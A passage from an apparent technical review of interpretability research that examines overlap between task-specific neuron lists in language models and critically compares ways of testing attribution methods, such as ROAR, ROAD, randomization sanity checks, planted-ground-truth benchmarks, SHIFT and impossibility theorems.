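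An untrained network has no mechanism for grammar, so this overlap must come from the similarity of the prompts and the structure of the network. Li and Li therefore use a baseline of 4.2% instead of chance. This is the average overlap at step 1 between each of these two tasks and a third, in which an adjective comes before the noun. The baseline is sensible but narrow, because it comes from just two pairs of closely related tasks. An untrained copy of the same model seems a more general control, and it takes little extra work when the prompts and code already exist.

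By step 85 of training, the two lists shared 53.6% of their neurons, far more than at the start, and most of the increase came in two sudden jumps. Physical reasoning tasks, which this small model had barely begun to learn, overlapped about as much with tasks in other domains as with one another, apart from a brief rise around step 20. So similar prompts can explain some of the overlap between related tasks, but probably not most of it in a trained model. This evidence comes from two training runs of one small model.

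Li and Li express overlap as a share of one list, so their figures are larger than the Jaccard overlaps for the same lists. A share of 15.3% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.083, and a share of 53.6% corresponds to 0.37.

They also found that for a single task, ranking neurons by signed score and by absolute score gave lists that overlapped by only 0.28. A signed ranking keeps only neurons that support the right answer, while an absolute ranking also keeps neurons that work against it. If strong positive and negative scores are equally common, half of the neurons in the absolute list will have negative scores, and the expected overlap is 0.33. The low overlap therefore mostly follows from how the rankings are defined. But comparing a signed list for one task with an absolute list for another would show little overlap even if the tasks were identical.

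### Shared neurons in legal reasoning

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons specific to law. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient on seven tasks, three of them legal, and kept the top 0.5% for each task. The number of neurons on all seven lists ranged from none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B.

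In Llama, these shared neurons alone make any two tasks overlap by at least 0.23. Such overlap is likely because the score estimates the effect of removing a neuron's whole activation, so a neuron the model needs to produce any answer at all will score high on every task. Attribution patching between two similar prompts would usually give such a neuron a low score.

Zeroing a task's list reduced accuracy on that task to almost nothing. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 0%. Each PIQA question has two options, so a model that had lost only this knowledge would still get about half of them right by guessing. The 0% score suggests that the model could no longer give a usable answer. In both Qwen3 models, zeroing any one task's list did similar damage to accuracy on nearly all the other tasks.

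Onami and colleagues then removed the shared neurons from each list. They report that zeroing the neurons left on a list hurt only that list's task, in all seven models. Other researchers could easily make the same correction, although it would still count a neuron on six of the seven lists as task-specific.

The paper describes accuracy after zeroing random neurons as almost identical to the baseline, but on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 43.6% in Qwen3-8B and fell from 39.8% to 7.4% in Gemma-3-12B. With changes that large, one random set per model isn't enough to judge the smaller effects. The paper also reports that the three legal tasks had relatively high overlap and tended to fail together, which may reflect legal knowledge or simply the way the questions are written.

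### Overlap between very long lists

Chance matters most when the lists are long. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs. For question answering, summarization and translation, they took the 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B with the highest average activation. They report an overlap between tasks of 68–72% in one figure, which they take as evidence of a general-purpose core, and 24–26% in another, which they take as evidence that each task has its own neurons.

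They describe both calculations in the same way and give no formula for overlap where they introduce the figures. The meaning of 24–26% depends on the denominator.

| Shared neurons divided by | Value for two random 40% lists |
|---|---|
| All neurons on either list (Jaccard) | 25% |
| The length of one list | 40% |
| All neurons in the layer | 16% |

If the 24–26% is a Jaccard overlap, the lists are as similar as random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 68–72%. If it is a share of the whole layer, the lists share 60–65% of their entries, which would be evidence for a common core of neurons instead of separate ones.

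Kabakibo and colleagues made repeat lists for the same task, using ten prompts for each. These overlapped by 59–70%, while lists for different tasks, made from 100 prompts each, overlapped by 68–72%. The repeat lists are noisier because they used fewer prompts, but the comparison gives no sign that the tasks differ.

The lists can be useful for saving memory without being specific to a task. In a test with an existing system for skipping neurons, Llama-3.2-3B answered 11.6% of questions from one dataset exactly right when it loaded high-scoring neurons, and 0.3% when it loaded random ones. The difference was much smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 35.7% exactly right with high-scoring neurons and 29.7% with random ones.

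### When the sharing is real

At least some of this overlap is real. Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and MLP blocks in pairs, separating the components that both tasks used from those that only one used. They counted a component only if it was in the top 10% on every prompt. Zeroing the shared components did the most damage on five of the six tasks. It should have done little harm if the scoring method had put them in both circuits by mistake. The components in only one circuit were more suspect, because zeroing them generally hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where zeroing the task's own components removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the other tasks'.

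There is also a plausible computational reason for some of the sharing. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, including three attention heads, were in all six circuits. One head in layer 15 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It attends heavily to the digits in addition, to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and to the names in IOI. It seems to find the relevant items in a prompt whatever the task, and a model that reuses such a head on new tasks will probably generalize better than one that learns a new head for each task.

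Earlier studies went further and took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite one in which the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects. A shared algorithm is plausible there, since both tasks involve picking an item from a list. But in the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG gave identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic, which the model is unlikely to solve in the same way. Ablation can show that two tasks need the same component, but showing that they use it for the same purpose requires looking at what it does on each task, as with the head in layer 15.

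### Acting on a list

A developer who removes a list of neurons to disable one ability needs to know which other abilities this will impair. Removing even the neuron circuits that count as task-specific considerably lowers accuracy on other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were zeroed.

Replacing a shorter list of neurons does less unintended damage. Han and colleagues found that replacing the top 0.05% of a task's neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points in other domains. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points. The intended drop, within the domain, was about three times as large, while the unintended drop in other domains was about 14 times as large.

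The place where a fact matters most also isn't necessarily the best place to edit a model's weights. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that locating a fact by causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. This can happen because causal tracing measures where existing information flows, while an edit only has to insert new information somewhere along that path. If information about a fact passes through three layers in turn, changing any of them can change the answer, even if the model stores the fact in only one.

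Later results support a limited role for localization. Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender in 2024, but only after a person had read the latents and judged which were irrelevant. Han and colleagues could predict which kinds of tasks an ablation would damage, but that is easier than predicting where to write a new fact. Li and Subramani warned about editing whole weight matrices, which many tasks may share. Their warning applies less directly to methods that change a single direction in the activations.

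The safest approach is to test the planned change itself on other tasks, including some with the same format but different content, because a list for multiple-choice law questions may mostly reflect the multiple-choice format rather than the law content.

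## Testing whether an attribution method is right

Testing a planned change on other tasks shows what that change does, but not whether the scoring method behind it will work on the next task. There is no direct way to check this, because it would mean comparing the method's scores with the true importances. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already had those importances wouldn't need the method.

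Researchers can measure the true effect of a single, precisely defined intervention, such as zeroing one attention head, as the earlier comparisons of attribution patching with real patching did. But people usually read a list of important features as a claim about what the model relies on as a whole, and no single measurement can verify that. Researchers therefore check for something that should happen if the scores are right but can also happen if they are wrong, such as a fall in accuracy when the top-ranked features are removed.

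### Deletion tests and retraining

Researchers often run deletion tests on image classifiers, replacing the top-ranked pixels with a fixed color and measuring how much accuracy falls. A good ranking should produce a steep fall, but a bad one can too, because the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues used a classifier that was right 76.7% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy was 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures with the same kind of damage, it reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the information needed, and the original classifier failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

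Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the retraining part of the test:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked share with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified pictures, and repeat this five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal.

They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table shows the results of both tests on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. A network trained on the intact photographs reached 66.7% accuracy. In each column, the new network receives only a tenth of the original pixels.

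| Ranking | Lowest-ranked tenth left (ROAR, lower is better) | Highest-ranked tenth left (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 12.4% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. In the ROAR column, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and integrated gradients all did worse than both a random ranking and an edge filter that doesn't use the network. The same was true on ImageNet and on a set of food photographs when 90% of the pixels were removed. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the picture (SmoothGrad) didn't help. But averaging the squares of those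 gradients (SmoothGrad-squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), gave rankings far better than random.

The right-hand column suggests that the basic methods have some value. When pixels were ranked by gradients, a network reached about 57% accuracy from the top tenth, about 56% from the bottom tenth, and 38% from a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking therefore contain more usable information than the pixels in general, so the ranking cannot be random. Under ROAR, the information at the bottom end counts against the method. Later work offers two explanations for why that information is there.

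### Negative scores and the shape of the holes

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that negative scores can cause accurate attributions to do badly in retraining tests. Suppose a classifier has to separate equal numbers of zebras and tigers, and stripes are visible in every zebra picture and half of the tiger pictures. Stripes are evidence for "zebra", so they get high scores in zebra pictures and negative scores in tiger pictures. Removing the top-ranked pixels then erases the stripes from the zebras but leaves them on the tigers. Before the removal, a third of the striped animals were tigers. Afterwards all of them are, so the retrained network can use stripes to identify tigers. This helps its accuracy, which lowers the attribution's result on the test even though the scores were accurate.

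Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores would remove the stripes from both animals. Hooker and colleagues had already tried squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking. Squaring moved the three basic methods from worse than a random ranking to slightly better. Negative scores can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random, but not why they did only slightly better after squaring.

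The other explanation is that the holes themselves give away the answer. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good method removes the pixels where the object was, and the retrained network only has to see which side the hole is on. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, write the information that the modified picture $x'$ contains about the class $C$ as

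$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{shape of the holes}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{offset}},$$

where $M$ is the mask that marks the removed pixels and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. ROAR should measure only the first term. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can see exactly where the holes are, which is easy when they all have the same color.

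The masks leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from the masks alone. With the masks from one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their revised test, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed color and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining the model also made little difference to the rankings with the new filling, so ROAD omits it and takes about 1% of the time needed with retraining.

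Agreement between two versions of a test is reassuring, but both could share a bias. Methods like integrated gradients explain a picture relative to a chosen baseline. Cai and colleagues object that a test checks a different comparison if it fills the removed pixels with something other than that baseline. They make the same objection to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which fills in the pixels with a generative model.

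### A preference for large holes

Both ROAR and ROAD also favor methods that remove pixels in solid blocks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show this with two procedures that ignore the network. One erases random pixels, and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same area. On another set of bird photographs, a network retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels was right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when the missing half was a rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors unless they are missing too, as they are inside a rectangle.

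ROAR would therefore rate a random rectangle as a much better explanation than random pixels. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seem to remove whole objects. An accurate method might well do that, but ROAR can't distinguish it from a method that only produces compact blobs.

Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps of existing methods. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. They argue that blurring shouldn't improve results in a sound test, because it uses no information about the network and so can't make a map more informative about the network.

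They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all information about the model. For example, a picture might have two pixels, each black or white at random, and a label that is the color of the first. One attribution method points to either the first pixel or the second, depending on the model. A processing step then changes every map to point to the first pixel. Removing that pixel always leaves no information about the label, so the processed maps get a perfect ROAR score even though they are the same for every model.

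The proof is convincing, but the blurring experiment is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems. Blurring a map adds no information, but it can still improve the estimate, just as averaging several noisy measurements usually gives a better estimate than any one of them. If importance varies smoothly across a picture, blurring should help. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias because they contain no information about the network.

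### The retrained network is a different network

Even without these leaks, ROAR would test a different network from the one the researcher wants to explain. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the original network uses only the first. A perfect attribution method ranks the first input at the top and the second at the bottom. But when the researcher removes the first input and retrains, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can delay the drop in accuracy until every copy of the input is removed.

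In their own demonstration, they generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained any signal, and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy, so the deletion test made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the four inputs with signal.

However, all 16 inputs also shared a source of noise, and the fitted linear model could use the 12 to cancel it. If one input is signal plus noise and another is only the noise, the best model subtracts the second from the first, even though the second carries no information about the signal. For this reason, a least-squares fit to data like these gives the 12 inputs nonzero weights. The deletion test correctly showed that the original model depended on them. ROAR instead measures whether the data contain enough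 information without them. The deletion test is the relevant one for claims about the circuits of a particular network.

Cai and colleagues try to keep the test closer to the original network by retraining only its last layer and keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. This is also about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated gradients did best on all three small image classifiers they tried, ahead of SmoothGrad and plain gradients. They count this in the test's favor, because theory predicts that integrated gradients will do best. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because if we trust the test for ranking integrated gradients first, that ranking can't also be strong evidence that integrated gradients is the best method.

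On SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did about as well in the test as a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the network is saturated along most of the path, so averaging over the path adds little. The other is cancellation, which they illustrate with the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both inputs rise together and the gradient is zero along the whole path, so both score zero. But setting either one alone to zero would change the output from 0 to 1.

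### Scoring a network with random weights

A different kind of test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for saliency maps, which color each pixel by its importance. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If the map stays the same, the method can't be describing what the network learned. In the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when the weights do. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

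Guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that their maps were independent of the model's parameters and training data, even though both methods had done well on other measures. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to debug a model.

Passing, however, is only weak evidence that a method is right. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network. Noise may also explain why some real methods pass. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified reacted to random weights. The paper suggests that this may be because random weights make the network's function less smooth, which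 adds noise to the gradients.

Failing the test may not be conclusive either, because the outcome depends on the pictures. When a picture has only one prominent object, even an accurate map of a trained network may resemble the map of a random one, since both highlight the same outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. A network trained to recognize the digit should give a different map from a network trained to recognize the shape beside it. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. The original test could therefore fail a method that does distinguish between networks on other pictures.

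### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such controls for interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar results from AI, where attribution methods, probes, SAEs and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

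The proposed remedy is a significance test. The researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or the correlation between importance scores and measured effects. They compute $T$ for the trained network, then for $B$ randomized copies of it, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

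The test needs few copies, and they don't need training. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper's experiments use linear probes. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe could estimate a place's location from its name with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 using the token embeddings alone, and about 0.38 after the embeddings had gone through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

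What a randomization test measures depends on which parts of the model are randomized. The geography experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it measured only what the later layers add. Randomizing everything would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography. Li and Li used a control of the same kind for their grammar tasks, with neuron overlap in an untrained Pythia-410M as the baseline.

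Testing an attribution method on a network with random weights is better for catching wrong labels for neurons than wrong importance scores. Some neurons in such a network do affect the output more than others, and the method may rank them correctly. But it would be wrong to call the top-ranked neurons "the sentiment neurons", because the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment.

*The Dead Salmons* describes passing such a test as a low bar. It treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because a method can beat every random copy and still return only one of several explanations that fit equally well.

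### Planting the answer

Some researchers create the missing ground truth by building data in which they know which inputs matter. *ChaosMining* (2024) computes a target from a few inputs with a known formula, then adds 100 irrelevant inputs. It also pastes small photographs onto backgrounds of random noise or flowers, and hides a spoken command in one of ten audio channels. A network learns the task, an attribution method ranks the inputs, and the benchmark counts how many of the top-ranked inputs matter.

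Plain gradients nearly always did best, ahead of integrated gradients, ablation and DeepLift. Ablation did better than gradients when the background was a flower photograph and the small picture was always in the center. The overall ranking is the opposite of the one Cai and colleagues expected from theory. One possible reason is that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives little credit to a relevant input whose value is close to zero. The paper suggests a zero baseline as a reason for the method's poor results on audio.

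Every method also did better on networks that predicted better. That points to a weakness in the design, because the researchers know which inputs matter for the task but not which ones the trained network uses. If a network memorizes some of the noise, a perfect attribution method will give that noise high scores, and the benchmark will count those scores as errors. Conversely, a method biased toward the middle of a picture would score well if the relevant inputs were always there.

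It isn't clear how far these results apply to large language models. *ChaosMining* tested small networks and standard image and audio models, all trained from scratch, but no large transformers. In ordinary text, hardly any word is irrelevant in the way a column of random numbers is. Even outside language, the advantage of gradients may be limited. *ChaosMining* also used each method to discard inputs step by step on a real customer satisfaction dataset. The paper lists the other three methods, but not gradients, as consistently beating traditional statistical models.

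Researchers can also plant a circuit inside a network to test more directly how well a method scores internal components. But a designed circuit is likely to be much tidier than one that emerges from training. For ordinary language models, the nearest thing to a known answer is a circuit that people worked out by hand, like the one for indirect object identification, and nobody can be sure that such circuits are complete.

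The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, so the benchmark can mark components submitted for that model as right or wrong. For real language models, it uses a measure that doesn't need a known circuit. Researchers submit either importance scores for a model's components or circuits of several sizes. The benchmark measures how faithfully each circuit reproduces the model's behavior, then takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which avoids choosing a single arbitrary cutoff. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask to decide which components to keep did best. A second track tests how well methods, including those based on SAE latents, find particular variables inside a model.

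*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution to the behavior was unstable were both particularly effective on the task's circuit track. These results fit the evidence that a lot of the error in these lists is random, since combining estimates and dropping unstable ones are standard ways to reduce random error. Neither strategy would remove a bias that all the methods share.

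Unlike *ChaosMining*, *MIB* tests real language models, but it can't mark their components as right or wrong. A circuit made mostly of general-purpose components would score well if it preserved the model's behavior, and so would either of two quite different circuits that preserved it equally well. On real models, the circuit track is a good test of whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, but it doesn't test whether the circuit is specific to that task.

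### Removing a spurious cue

Another way to test an attribution method is to use its list of important latents in a task and check the result. The best-known test of this kind for SAE latents is SHIFT, in which Marks and colleagues ablated latents to stop a profession classifier from using gender. They trained the classifier on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted whether someone was a nurse or a professor, then tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The ablation works only if the high-scoring latents affect the classifier, so this is a better test than checking whether a list looks sensible.

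The test was easier than it seemed. Of the 55 ablated latents, ten came from the SAE at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token. The table compares ablating different groups of latents in Pythia-70M. It also shows the result of using no SAE and instead training a new classifier on the biographies after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of gender and profession.

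| What is removed | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words, before training | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten token-level latents account for most of SHIFT's effect, and deleting the words works even better. The last row isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because its classifier reads from layer 1, while SHIFT's reads from layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gives 86.5%, still about as good as SHIFT. A dictionary that had learned nothing beyond individual words could therefore pass this test, so the result is weak evidence that SAE latents capture gender as a concept.

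SHIFT can still be a good procedure, but it needs a harder test, with a cue that nobody can delete by searching for words. For example, the test could use a reward model (a model that scores a language model's answers during training) that favors flattering answers over correct ones. Later tests have used more complex data, but mostly with simple pairs of concepts, such as whether a review is positive and what kind of product it is about.

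The test is also lenient towards false positives. A person reads the top-ranked latents and leaves alone any that have nothing to do with gender, so a ranking can contain many irrelevant latents without losing accuracy. A ranking does badly mainly when it misses latents that matter. This is reasonable for a method that produces a shortlist for people to read, but not for one whose output goes straight into an automatic edit.

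### Questions that the scores can't answer

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, take a mathematical approach. They prove that for some questions about a model, a whole family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing. The result has three premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline (or its average output).
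- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend near the input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two. The questions are about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. A rejected loan applicant might ask this about their income.

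A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score of $x$ | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $x + 3x(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in both models, because the output rises by 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ helps in the first model and hurts in the second. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the models apart, so if they answer "it helps" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ in the first model and $1-p$ in the second. Someone who never saw the score could do equally well by tossing a weighted coin.

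The same problem occurs in models with many features. Suppose the first input is 1 and we add $3x_1(1-x_1)$ to the model. This term is zero at both the baseline and the input, and it doesn't depend on any other feature, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give every feature a score of zero for it. Both methods are linear, so adding the term doesn't change the model's attribution scores. But it lowers the slope with respect to $x_1$ at the input by 3, which is enough to reverse the slope's sign in many models.

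The richness premise rules out simple models. If we knew the model was a straight line, we could get the slope exactly by dividing the score by the distance from the baseline. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that the scores can't guarantee an answer, but it doesn't show that they are usually misleading in trained networks. And the score of 1 correctly measures the effect of setting $x$ to zero, which lowers the output by 1 in both models.

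Bilodeau and colleagues themselves suggest querying the model directly. Running the model at 1.1 shows what it does there, and that one run is enough to tell the two models in the table apart. For very small changes to many features, one backward pass gives all the slopes. The gradient isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Direct queries work only when the question is precise and there are few enough queries to run. A loan applicant has a handful of features to query, but a language model has far too many active latents to query one by one, so researchers still need attribution scores to decide which interventions to try first.
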